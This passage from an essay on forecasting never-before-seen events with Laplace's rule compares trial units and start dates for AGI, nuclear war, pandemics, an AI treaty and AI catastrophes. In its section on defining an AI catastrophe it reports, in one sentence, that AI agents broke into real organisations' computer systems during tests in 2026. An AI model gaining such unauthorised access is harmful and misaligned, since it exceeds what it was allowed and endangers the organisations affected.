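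A 1,600-fold increase is half the recent pace in orders of magnitude and would bring the largest run close to the end of his aggressive path, so it is a more believable upper figure than the continued trend. With this growth, his four computing models average about 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the direct conversion from researcher-years. As in 2021, much of the difference comes from the choice of start date.

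Davidson's overall estimate averages the results from different trial units. He calculated in advance that if AGI had not been developed by 2025, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent. But computing has grown faster than he forecast, so more trials have failed than he assumed. The calculation is also of little use for estimating how many trials will take place by 2036.

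All these estimates assume that AGI has not yet arrived, which is disputed in 2026. Davidson's definition requires a system that can do "virtually any" cognitive task, and people can disagree about how many tasks it may fail and which humans to compare it with. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* was willing to treat AGI as a series of trials, but had quibbles about whether an outcome really was AGI or only some degree of it. This mattered little in 1956, when no machine came close. But if AGI arrives by degrees, forecasters who use the same trial unit and start date can disagree about whether the latest trial failed, and the estimates no longer apply for anyone who thinks it succeeded.

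## Nuclear war and pandemics

The record for nuclear war is less doubtful than the record for AGI, but a forecaster still has to define the event. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines it as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. By that definition, it has happened once, in August 1945, when the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

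Baum and colleagues calculate that one nuclear war in 72 years gives a frequency of 1.4 per cent a year, but they reject this as an estimate, partly because the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation in 1945. The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the start date. The first nuclear test took place on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima. If the record starts with the test, it contains one real success and one virtual success, and the chance of another such attack in 2027 is 2.4 per cent. If the record starts with Hiroshima, the opening attack doesn't count, and the chance is 1.2 per cent.

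Nuclear war can be defined more narrowly as an exchange, in which two nuclear-armed states use nuclear weapons against each other. This has never happened, and it was impossible before 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If 2026 ends without an exchange, the record will be 77.3 years long, and the estimated chance of an exchange in 2027 will be 1/(77.3 + 1), or 1.3 per cent.

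### Start dates for a nuclear exchange

One could argue for several later start dates. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, which put a nuclear power at war with a country that other nuclear powers were arming. In February 2026 the New START treaty, which had limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired without a replacement.

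| Start date | Length of record at the end of 2026 | Chance in 2027 | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | 77.3 years | 1.3% | 11% |
| December 1991 | 35.0 years | 2.8% | 22% |
| May 1998 | 28.6 years | 3.4% | 26% |
| February 2022 | 4.9 years | 17% | 67% |
| February 2026 | 0.9 years | 53% | 92% |

The estimate in the last row is absurd, although the end of the treaty probably did make the world more dangerous. The 17 per cent in the row above has the same fault in a milder form. Starting the count in February 2022 means treating the whole Cold War as irrelevant to the risk today, even though the main reason for choosing that date is that relations between Russia and the West have come to resemble those of the Cold War.

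A forecaster can keep the earlier years but weight them differently. If the hazard fell to a tenth of its Cold War level in 1991 and rose back in 2022, the 42.3 years before the Soviet collapse and the 4.9 years since the invasion count in full, while the 30.2 years between them count as 3.0. The record then equals 50.2 years at today's hazard, which gives a 2.0 per cent chance of an exchange in 2027.

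The estimate is higher if today is also more dangerous than the Cold War was. If the hazard since February 2022 has been ten times as high as in the 72.5 years before, those years count as 7.2 and the chance is 7.6 per cent. Few people who remember the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would accept that assumption, and 7.6 per cent is still less than half the 17 per cent that comes from discarding the earlier years.

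### Warhead-years and pairs of states

Using calendar years as the trial unit gives 1950, when the world had fewer than 400 warheads, the same weight as 1986, when it had about 70,000. If each warhead adds its own chance of an accident, a theft or a mistaken launch, warhead-years are a better unit.

The data on warhead numbers are reasonably good. *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, a table republished by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, gives annual totals by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. With the two missing years filled in, the totals from 1949 to 2009 add up to 2.2 million warhead-years. Kristensen estimated 22,600 warheads in 2010, and *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) gives a total of more than 17,000 for 2013. *World nuclear forces*, a *SIPRI Yearbook* chapter (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), gives 12,187 for January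 2026. Linear interpolation between these figures adds about 270,000 warhead-years and brings the total to 2.46 million.

If 2027 has about 12,200 warheads, the exposure ratio is 12,200/2,460,000, and the chance of an exchange is 0.5 per cent. This is well below the calendar figure because the average year since 1949 had about 31,600 warheads, over two and a half times as many as now. At the end of 1986, the same method would have put the chance of an exchange in 1987 at 5 per cent.

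The totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and the world total is still falling only because these are being dismantled. Military stockpiles, which contain the usable weapons, grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, also warn against comparing today's numbers with those of the 1950s, because modern forces are far more capable. A government decides whether to go to war, rather than deciding independently whether to fire each warhead. Halving an arsenal of 5,000 might therefore halve the risk of a storage accident, but it would reduce the risk that a crisis ends in war by much less.

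An exchange needs two states, so another possible trial unit is one year for each pair of nuclear-armed states. n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counts five nuclear states in 1970, eight in 2002 and nine since North Korea's first test in 2006. The number of pairs therefore rose from one in 1949 to 10 in 1970, 28 in 2002 and 36 in 2006. If each state is counted from its first test (or, for Israel, from a suspected test in 1979), the yearly numbers of pairs add up to 1,584 pair-years by the end of 2026. On this count, the chance of an exchange in 2027 is 36/(1,584 + 36), or 2.2 per cent.

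| Clock, from August 1949 | Exposure to the end of 2026 | Exposure in 2027 | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead-years | 2.46 million | 12,200 | 0.5% |
| Calendar years | 77.3 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Pair-years | 1,584 | 36 | 2.2% |

Leaving out friendly pairs, such as Britain and France, hardly changes the result, because the number of hostile pairs has grown in roughly the same way as the number of other pairs. If we count only the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with China and Pakistan, the five pairs have accumulated 241 pair-years and will add five more in 2027, which gives an estimate of 2.0 per cent.

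A forecaster who uses pairs of nuclear states must apply the formula once, to all the pairs together. The United States and Russia have gone 77.3 years without an exchange, so the formula gives them a 1.3 per cent chance, the same as the calendar figure for any two nuclear states. For India and Pakistan, with only 28.6 years, it gives 3.4 per cent, which would make an exchange between them more likely than an exchange between any two nuclear states, and that is impossible. Applying the formula to each of the 36 pairs and treating them as independent gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one exchange in 2027. The total is so high because each calculation adds a virtual success, which in effect assumes 36 nuclear exchanges that never happened.

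The choice among these three trial units changes the estimate by a factor of about four and a half, while moving the start date from 1949 to 2022 changes it by a factor of 13. With a 2022 start, all three give about 17 per cent, because the numbers of warheads and pairs have changed little since then.

### Close calls as trials

In October 1960 a new American radar system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. It had detected the moon rising over Norway. Officers dismissed the alarm, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. An analyst could treat each such incident as a trial, since it seems a much more direct opportunity for war than an ordinary year.

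In 2022, a member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the yearly chance of a nuclear detonation from a list of 16 close calls since 1953. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (16 + 1)/(69 + 2), or 24 per cent, of a close call in a given year. None of the 16 had led to a detonation, so the forecaster put the chance that the next one would at 5.8 per cent. (The rule actually gives 1/18, or 5.6 per cent.) Multiplying 24 per cent by 5.8 per cent gives about a 1.4 per cent chance of a detonation each year.

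This looks like new information about the risk, but almost all of it comes from the calendar. Let C be the number of close calls in T years, none of which escalated. The calculation is

(C+1)/(T+2) × 1/(C+2) = (C+1)/(C+2) × 1/(T+2).

The second fraction on the right is Laplace's rule for T quiet years, which gives 1/71, or 1.4 per cent, when T is 69. Only the first fraction depends on the number of close calls, and it always lies between one half and one. With 16 close calls it is 17/18, and with 60 it would be 61/62. A longer list of close calls raises their estimated frequency but lowers the estimated danger of each, and the two effects nearly cancel.

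If historians found ten more false alarms in the archives, this method would not change the estimated risk of war. Each discovery would show that the world had survived one more alarm, even though many people would take it as a sign that the world was more dangerous than they thought. Rethink Priorities (2019), a research organisation, describes disagreement over whether close calls could mean that war nearly happened many times or that an alarm rarely gets far. Its report leans slightly towards the second reading because so many of the stories end with officers finding no other sign of an attack, but it calls this very weak evidence.

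The cancellation depends on future close calls being as frequent as past ones. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents from 1945 to January 2018, including the Second World War, and 57 of them came after the Soviet test of 1949. That is 0.83 a year over the 68.5 years from the test to the list's publication in March 2018. Laplace's rule gives each new incident a 1/59 chance of leading to an exchange.

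| Pace of incidents assumed | Incidents per year | Chance of an exchange per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pace since 2000 | 0.55 | 0.9% |
| Average since 1949 | 0.83 | 1.4% |
| Pace of the 1960s | 2.0 | 3.4% |

If incidents occur at their average rate, the estimate is 1.4 per cent, the same as from counting years. Counting incidents gives a different estimate only if we expect more or fewer of them than average, and the estimate then changes in proportion.

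It is hard to tell from the list whether incidents have become less frequent. Baum and colleagues say they did not try to make it comprehensive, and that it probably covers the United States better than other countries and conventional wars better than nuclear terrorism. Rethink Priorities adds that governments may not yet have declassified the details of recent incidents. If half of the incidents since 2000 are still secret, the rate since then has been 1.1 a year, which is above the average since 1949.

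It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Six of the 20 entries for the 1960s come from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 or the days just after it. In one, a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine came under attack with practice depth charges. In another, a bear at an air force site in Minnesota set off an alarm that nearly sent bombers into the air from Wisconsin. Counting the six as one incident does not change the estimate at the average pace, because of the cancellation, but it lowers the estimate at the 1960s pace from 3.4 to 2.8 per cent.

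The list can also help compare the three clocks. If incidents are a fair sign of danger and the hazard per unit of a clock is constant, incidents should occur at a steady rate on that clock. The busiest full decade after 1949, the 1960s, had five times as many incidents as the quietest. Per warhead-year, the highest rate was 14 times the lowest, because there were six incidents in the 1950s, when arsenals were small, and only four in the 1970s, when they were large. Per pair-year, the highest rate was 19 times the lowest. The rate was therefore steadiest per calendar year, but a fivefold variation is far from constant, and an incomplete list of incidents is only an indirect guide to the danger of war.

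### Judging how close the calls were

With Laplace's rule, the number of close calls cancels out, because we estimate the danger of each one only from the fact that none led to war. A historian who knows what happened in 1962 might instead judge the danger directly. Twice as many equally dangerous crises would then mean twice the risk.

Graves estimates how often nuclear crises occur from just two, in 1962 and 1983. In the second, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as an American missile at a time when Soviet leaders feared a first strike. It came 21 years after the first, and no such crisis followed in the 36 years to 2019, so he estimates one every 57 years. He represents the chance that a crisis leads to war with a distribution centred on about 44 per cent, with most of its weight between 30 and 60 per cent. President Kennedy's own estimate for 1962 was similar, between a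 third and a half.

Graves reports an 11 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years, but his inputs seem to imply about 27 per cent. Those inputs are one crisis every 57 years and a 44 per cent chance of war in each, which together give a 0.8 per cent chance of war per year.

Odds this high are believable only if there have been very few crises. If each crisis had a 44 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of surviving two would be about 31 per cent, which is unremarkable, but the chance of surviving 16 would be about 1 in 12,000. For there to have been an even chance that all 57 incidents since 1949 would pass without war, the average risk per incident must have been about 1.2 per cent. Anyone who says that dozens of crises each had about an even chance of ending in nuclear war therefore has to explain how the world survived them all against extremely long odds.

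The engineer Martin Hellman used a longer chain of steps, which Baum and colleagues describe. From the historical record, he estimated that events that might start a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year, and that one third of them become such a crisis. The remaining two steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, have no historical record, and he gave each a probability of 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of full-scale war of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from the two steps without data.

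Historians have not settled how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues cite one study that found many came quite close and another that found none had since 1945. They decline to estimate a probability themselves. The absence of a nuclear war can at least rule out the highest estimates. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler in 2013 put the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.02 and 7 per cent, with a median of 0.9 per cent. Graves points out that a constant 7 per cent a year would have given a 99 per cent chance of a war in the 70 years since 1949.

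### Why some forecasters go below Laplace

In her Rethink Priorities report, Luisa Rodriguez combined historical frequency with surveys and forecasts. She estimated the annual probability of any nuclear war at 1.1 per cent and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent. The first figure is close to the calendar estimate, but her sources disagreed widely.

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
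|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency since 1945 | Nuclear weapons used in war | 1.4% |
| Survey of experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| Survey of experts, 2008 | Nuclear war killing at least a million people by 2100 | 0.39% |
| Survey of security experts, 2015 | Exchange between NATO states and Russia within 20 years | 0.24% |
| Forecasters with strong records, 2018 | Nuclear attack by a state causing at least one death before 2021 | 0.40% |

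These estimates cover different events over different periods, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. The last group also gave a 3 per cent chance that an attack, if one came, would kill someone in Russia. From this, Rodriguez infers that the chance of an American–Russian exchange is about 0.01 per cent a year. Her 0.38 per cent matches the simple average of 0.9, 0.24 and 0.01, so it depends mostly on the highest of the three. She warns that her results look more precise than they are.

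Several Samotsvety forecasters thought in 2022 that even 0.38 per cent was too high for the years since the Cold War. They said that Laplace's rule tends to overestimate and that nobody wants a nuclear war. They also thought that governments had learnt from past close calls and had better ways to calm a crisis, and that warning systems had become less likely to register weather as missiles. They trusted the forecasters with strong records more than the other sources. One of them put the normal risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, then multiplied it by ten because of the war in Ukraine to get about 1 per cent.

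To get from a record with no nuclear exchange to 0.1 per cent, a forecaster who assumes one virtual success and a constant hazard would need a prior with a median wait of about 920 years, as judged in 1949. Few people in 1949 would have been so optimistic, and the wish to avoid war, which was just as strong then, does not seem enough to justify such a prior. Better warning systems and lessons learnt are more useful arguments, because they are reasons to think the hazard has fallen. If it fell tenfold after 1991 and stayed there, the 42.3 Cold War years would count as 423 years at the lower hazard, and the chance of an exchange in 2027 would be 0.2 per cent. So a forecaster who believes in a large improvement can get close to 0.1 per cent without an extreme prior.

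The improvement is less certain than that calculation makes it look. Rethink Priorities found some evidence of better early-warning radar, though less than it had expected, and noted that digital systems are more open to cyber attack. The risk has also never been constant over time. In a discussion of the Samotsvety forecast, one critic compared the problem to estimating the chance of a cancelled flight during a snowstorm, which is better based on past storms than on the average over all flights. The critic wanted a comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis and perhaps half a dozen other episodes. The forecasters replied that the situation was more like the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Neither side could settle the matter by counting, because no nuclear exchange has ever occurred, either in a crisis or in a calmer period.

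### Pandemics since the Black Death

A severe pandemic here means one that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within ten years. The last was probably the Black Death, which had largely ended by 1353. The influenza of 1918 killed somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and COVID-19 killed well under 1 per cent.

By the end of 2026, 673 years will have passed since the Black Death without a comparable pandemic. The Black Death does not count as an event because the record starts with it, so the estimated chance of another such pandemic in the next century is 100/(673 + 100), or 13 per cent. Wrongly counting the Black Death would raise the estimate to 24 per cent.

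The world had fewer than 400 million people after the Black Death and has more than 8 billion now. If a new disease is equally likely to start in any person in any year, the person-year is the right trial unit. The table uses rounded figures from the usual historical population estimates.

| Period | Average population (billions) | Person-years (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1353–1500 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.55 | 110 |
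| 1700–1800 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 1800–1900 | 1.25 | 125 |
| 1900–1950 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 1950–2000 | 4.2 | 210 |
| 2000–2026 | 7.2 | 195 |
| Total | | 875 |

The United Nations projects that the world's population will peak at a little over 10 billion later this century. If it averages 9.8 billion over the next hundred years, that century will contain 980 billion person-years, more than the 875 billion since the Black Death. The chance of a severe pandemic in that century is then 980/(875 + 980), or 53 per cent, four times the estimate based on calendar years.

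Even that clock may run too slowly, because disease spreads through contact between people, and the number of possible contacts rises with the square of the population. Counting pairs of people instead of individuals gives about 77 per cent. None of these clocks accounts for medicine, sanitation and vaccines, which reduce the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe.

The record slightly favours counting years over counting person-years. At the end of 1900, a forecaster who counted years would have given an 81 per cent chance of no severe pandemic before the end of 2026, while one who counted person-years would have given 42 per cent. The absence of a severe pandemic since then is therefore about twice as likely if years are the right unit.

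The definition also affects the start date. Epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas may have killed about a tenth of humanity, but over a century. Without the ten-year limit, they might count as an occurrence, and the period without one would begin around 1600. Someone who thinks antibiotics and modern public health changed the risk substantially might prefer to begin in 1950.

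| Start date | Next century, counting years | Next century, counting person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1353 | 13% | 53% |
| 1600 | 19% | 56% |
| 1950 | 56% | 71% |

Moving the start from 1353 to 1600 raises the calendar-year estimate by half but barely changes the person-year estimate, because few of the person-years came before 1600. A forecaster chooses the 1950 start because medicine has made the world safer, yet, as with the bridge with new cables, that start gives the highest estimate in both columns.

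The record can also start early enough to include the Black Death. If it starts in AD 1 and contains no other pandemic of this size, the calendar estimate for the next century falls from 13 to 9 per cent, because one pandemic in 2,026 years is a low rate. But the estimate in person-years rises from 53 to roughly 70 per cent, because the population was small in those early centuries and relatively few person-years preceded the Black Death.

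It is doubtful whether the records go back that far, though. The Plague of Justinian in the sixth century may also have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and historians disagree about its toll. Sevilla and Erdil's list for a lower threshold of 3 per cent of humanity has three pandemics since about AD 165. Leaving out the first and adding the virtual success gives a 15 per cent chance of another such pandemic in the next century. That is only slightly more than the 13 per cent for a pandemic over three times as deadly, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

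### Laboratory-years and worker-years

A laboratory accident could also start a pandemic, and scientists have argued in print about which trial unit to use for that risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk from work on influenza viruses that spread more easily. No such work had caused a pandemic, so they began with two estimates of how often laboratory staff become infected.

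American high-containment laboratories reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. The laboratories of one government institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, which is 317 full-time worker-years at 2,000 hours a year. That rate is about 1 per cent per worker-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied both rates by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker starts a global outbreak, and got 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year and 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year.

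The two results look fairly close, but comparing them requires knowing how many people work in a laboratory. With ten full-time workers, 1 per cent per worker-year becomes about 10 per cent per laboratory-year, 50 times the rate from the first set of data. The two infection rates agree only if the average laboratory has the equivalent of a fifth of one full-time worker. That could be true, since a registered laboratory may stand empty for much of the year, but for a busy laboratory the choice of unit matters a great deal. Over ten years, ten laboratories with three full-time workers each accumulate 100 laboratory-years and 300 worker-years. The chance of a pandemic is then 1 to 10 per cent if calculated from laboratory-years, and 14 to 84 per cent if calculated from worker-years.

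Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory did this kind of research, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that rates from laboratories in general were a poor guide to the risk at his, which had extra safeguards and specially trained staff. After allowing for these, he estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

He was right that an average laboratory-year may be a poor guide to a year in an unusually careful laboratory. But no record of safe operation could support his figure. By Laplace's rule, even 2,044 laboratory-years without an infection would leave about a 1 in 2,000 chance of one in the next year, and a single laboratory has at most a few decades of experience. The rest of the reduction has to come from assumptions about how well each safeguard works and whether several could fail together. A mistake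 in any of those assumptions would change the estimate far more than the choice between laboratories and workers.

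## The first binding AI treaty and the first AI catastrophe

The formula for events that have never happened applies to a binding AI treaty only if no such treaty exists, which depends on what counts as one. On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and seven other parties signed that day. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI.

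Signing a treaty doesn't commit a state to carrying it out until the state ratifies it. The Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe (LexBlog). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but it is not a member state (Council of Europe, 2026). Of the 21 parties that had signed by October 2026, only the EU had ratified (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

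| Event | Occurrences by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A binding AI treaty opens for signature | One (September 2024) |
| Someone ratifies a binding AI treaty | One (May 2026) |
| A binding AI treaty enters into force | None |
| A binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI | None |

A forecaster estimating the probability of the third event might count from the day the Convention opened. If nobody else ratifies before the end of 2026, the record is 2.3 years long, and the formula gives a 30 per cent chance of a fifth ratification in 2027 and 68 per cent within five years. But this treats the fifth ratification as a single event that could come at any moment, even though four more governments have to act first.

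Counting ratifications instead gives one success in 2.3 years, plus the virtual success. If q is t/(T+t), the chance of at least four more within a further time t is

q⁴ × (1 + 4(1 − q)).

The second calculation gives the treaty a 49 per cent chance of entering into force in the next five years, but only a 3 per cent chance in 2027 alone, a tenth of the first estimate. It is better than the first because it takes into account that only one of the five required ratifications has arrived. It still assumes that ratifications come independently and at a steady rate, which is doubtful. The Council of Europe's earlier Convention on Cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004.

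Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, discusses why governments have been slow to ratify the treaty. Some need a vote in parliament or new domestic law, whereas the EU already had its AI Act to build on. Entry into force would also set up a conference of the parties to interpret the treaty and monitor how states apply it. Governments may not want this oversight if their competitors aren't making the same commitments. If that is the main obstacle, ratifications are likely to come together or not at all.

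### A treaty that limits frontier AI

The fourth event in the table, a treaty limiting the development of frontier AI, is the one that people worried about advanced AI usually have in mind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such a treaty might cap the computing power that developers can use or forbid them to train certain systems. The Convention does neither, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. It also lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its main obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take other measures. Hoxtell expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to make the Convention less effective.

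So the count for this narrower event is zero, and the estimate depends on the start date. The table uses three start dates: 1956, when AI research began as a field; May 2014, when governments first met at the UN to discuss autonomous weapons; and November 2023, when the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

| Start date | Record at the end of 2026 | Chance in 2027 | Chance in the next five years |
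|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 71 years | 1.4% | 7% |
| May 2014 | 12.6 years | 7% | 28% |
| November 2023 | 3.2 years | 24% | 61% |

None of these dates is very good. Hardly any government in the 1970s wanted to limit AI, so the absence of a treaty then is weak evidence about the next five years. The talks that began in 2014 concern weapons rather than frontier models. Bletchley fits the subject best, but it has the same problem as a wedding in Gott's argument, because people began asking about a treaty around the time governments began meeting.

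The Council of Europe's treaty is a small test of these start dates. When the Bletchley summit opened, the estimated chance that a binding AI treaty of any kind would open for signature within a year would have been 1.5 per cent with a start date of 1956, about 10 per cent with 2014, and 39 per cent with spring 2022, when the Council of Europe's negotiators first met. The treaty opened for signature ten months after the summit began. One success can't show which start date was right, but the draft that the negotiators had already published would have been better evidence than any of the three counts.

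### Summits and negotiations as trials

A forecaster could count meetings at which governments might have agreed to a treaty, instead of years. After Bletchley, governments held AI summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. If all four count as failures, Laplace's rule gives the next summit a 1/6, or 17 per cent, chance of producing a treaty that limits frontier AI. If there is one summit a year, the chance over the next five years is 5/(4 + 5 + 1), or 50 per cent.

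Someone else might add four UN meetings and conferences on military AI from the same period. That lowers the chance of a treaty at the next meeting to 1/10, but it also implies about twice as many meetings in the next five years, so the five-year estimate hardly changes (10/19, or 53 per cent). Lengthening the list of nuclear close calls likewise lowers the chance per event without changing the forecast much.

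The bigger problem is that governments didn't try to agree a binding treaty at any of the four summits. They came to negotiate declarations and voluntary commitments, and in Paris the United States and the United Kingdom didn't sign even the non-binding statement. A summit with no draft treaty on the agenda hardly counts as a failed trial. A formal negotiation with a mandate to limit frontier AI would be a much better trial, but none has taken place. With zero trials, Laplace's rule gives the first negotiation an even chance of success, and that figure comes entirely from the prior.

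If the trial unit is a year, a decade in which no government is interested in a treaty lowers the estimate as much as a decade of failed talks. Neither years nor summits fit well as trials, because governments choose whether to agree to a treaty. A failed summit might show that the major powers are far apart, or they might use it to settle the terms of a later agreement. The chance of a treaty at the next summit should fall in the first case and rise in the second, but Laplace's rule lowers it in both.

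Governments' preferences could also change quickly. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey of 350 foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. More than 70 per cent thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9 per cent thought that an accident would make little difference. This links the treaty forecast to the catastrophe forecast. Suppose that the chance of a treaty in the next five years is 5 per cent without a serious accident and 30 per cent with one. Counting from 1956 gives the accident a chance of about 7 per cent, which makes the overall chance of a treaty 6.6 per cent. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives the accident a 55 per cent chance, which nearly triples the overall chance of a treaty to 19 per cent.

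The experts in the same survey thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding deal, although CFR calls the prospect dim. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds the strongest common ground in testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. In the United States, this testing is voluntary under an executive order of June 2026. If the two countries made it binding, forecasters would disagree about whether the event had happened, because a rule about testing before release limits what companies may sell more than what they may develop. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament has called for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which might be a clearer case.

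*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts for a related event that needs only one government to act. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it would have been the first occurrence under a slightly looser question.

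The experts' dates also differ from the formula's pattern. If the chance is 50 per cent by 2030, a constant yearly chance would bring it to 75 per cent by about 2034, as the experts said. The formula wouldn't reach 75 per cent until the late 2030s, because each year without a restriction lowers its estimate for later years. The experts apparently don't expect a few such years to make a restriction less likely. This seems the better assumption, because governments may feel more pressure to impose one as AI improves.

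### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Here, an AI catastrophe means a single event in which the malfunction of an AI system kills at least 1,000 people. No such event is on record, but at least one past event would qualify under a fairly similar definition.

Whether an AI catastrophe has already happened depends partly on what counts as AI. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on false sensor readings repeatedly pushed their noses down. If the threshold is 100 deaths and any automated control system counts as AI, these crashes are two AI catastrophes. The rules for the prediction market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, on Manifold, exclude ordinary software bugs and simple machine-learning systems such as speech recognition.

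Definitions of an AI catastrophe also differ on whether the AI has to malfunction. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the rules of several forecasting questions. Those on the forecasting site Metaculus require a system that behaves unexpectedly, which rules out disasters that a person ordered or that resulted from careless supervision. Other questions include any disaster in which someone used AI, even in war, where AI-assisted weapons could eventually kill many people without malfunctioning.

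Forecasters also have to say how long one event may last. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* allows three days. By contrast, Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* counts the total deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars, so those deaths could count as the catastrophe even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

Many questions also accept financial damage as an alternative to deaths. A reader of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* pointed out that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had reduced the value of technology companies by about $1 trillion when it became popular, and asked whether that would count. Most of the questions exclude it. If they didn't, that fall in share prices would already count as the first trillion-dollar AI disaster.

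In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computer systems of several real organisations during tests. These breaches count as several occurrences if the event is defined as unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, but as none if it requires at least 1,000 deaths. A forecaster who started the record at the release of ChatGPT and counted four such breaches would give a 67 per cent chance of another in 2027, whereas the formula for a record with no occurrences gives 20 per cent.

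Once the count is zero, though, the size of the threshold has no effect at all. The formula gives the same 20 per cent for a malfunction that kills 1,000 people and for one that kills a billion, since neither has happened. That can't be right, because every event of the second kind is also one of the first. Human forecasters do allow for size. In April 2025 traders on Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* and its companion questions gave these chances:

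| Deaths in one AI disaster before 2040 | Manifold | Formula, from 1956 | Formula, from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% | 18% | 86% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% | 18% | 86% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% | 18% | 86% |
| At least 1 million | 25% | 18% | 86% |
| At least 10 million | 18% | 18% | 86% |

If disasters arrive at constant rates, the traders' figures imply that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster only about a third less frequent. Such a slow decline may reflect the markets more than the risks of AI, since very few people trade on these questions. On a similar set of questions about disasters before 2029, *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found a 55 per cent chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56 per cent chance of at least 10,000, although the second figure cannot exceed the first. Still, the traders' forecast is better than one that gives every death toll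 the same probability.

### Users, models and agents

For the threshold of 1,000 deaths, counting years from 1956 gives a 1.4 per cent chance of a catastrophe in 2027. Counting from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives 20 per cent. The later date is meant to exclude years when AI systems could rarely do much harm, but it also excludes years when companies were already using machine learning in cars, factories and financial markets. Exposure therefore began before ChatGPT and rose with its release.

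A forecaster can measure that rise by counting use. OpenAI has announced figures for ChatGPT's weekly users of 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. Assume that the number rose steadily from zero to the first figure and from each figure to the next, and has stayed at 900 million since. The users then add up to 1.78 billion user-years by the end of 2026. Another year at 900 million gives

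0.9/(1.78 + 0.9) = 34 per cent,

even though the number of users has stopped growing. The estimate is higher than the 20 per cent from calendar years because half of all the use took place in the last year. If 2027 instead averages 1.35 billion users, the estimate is 43 per cent.

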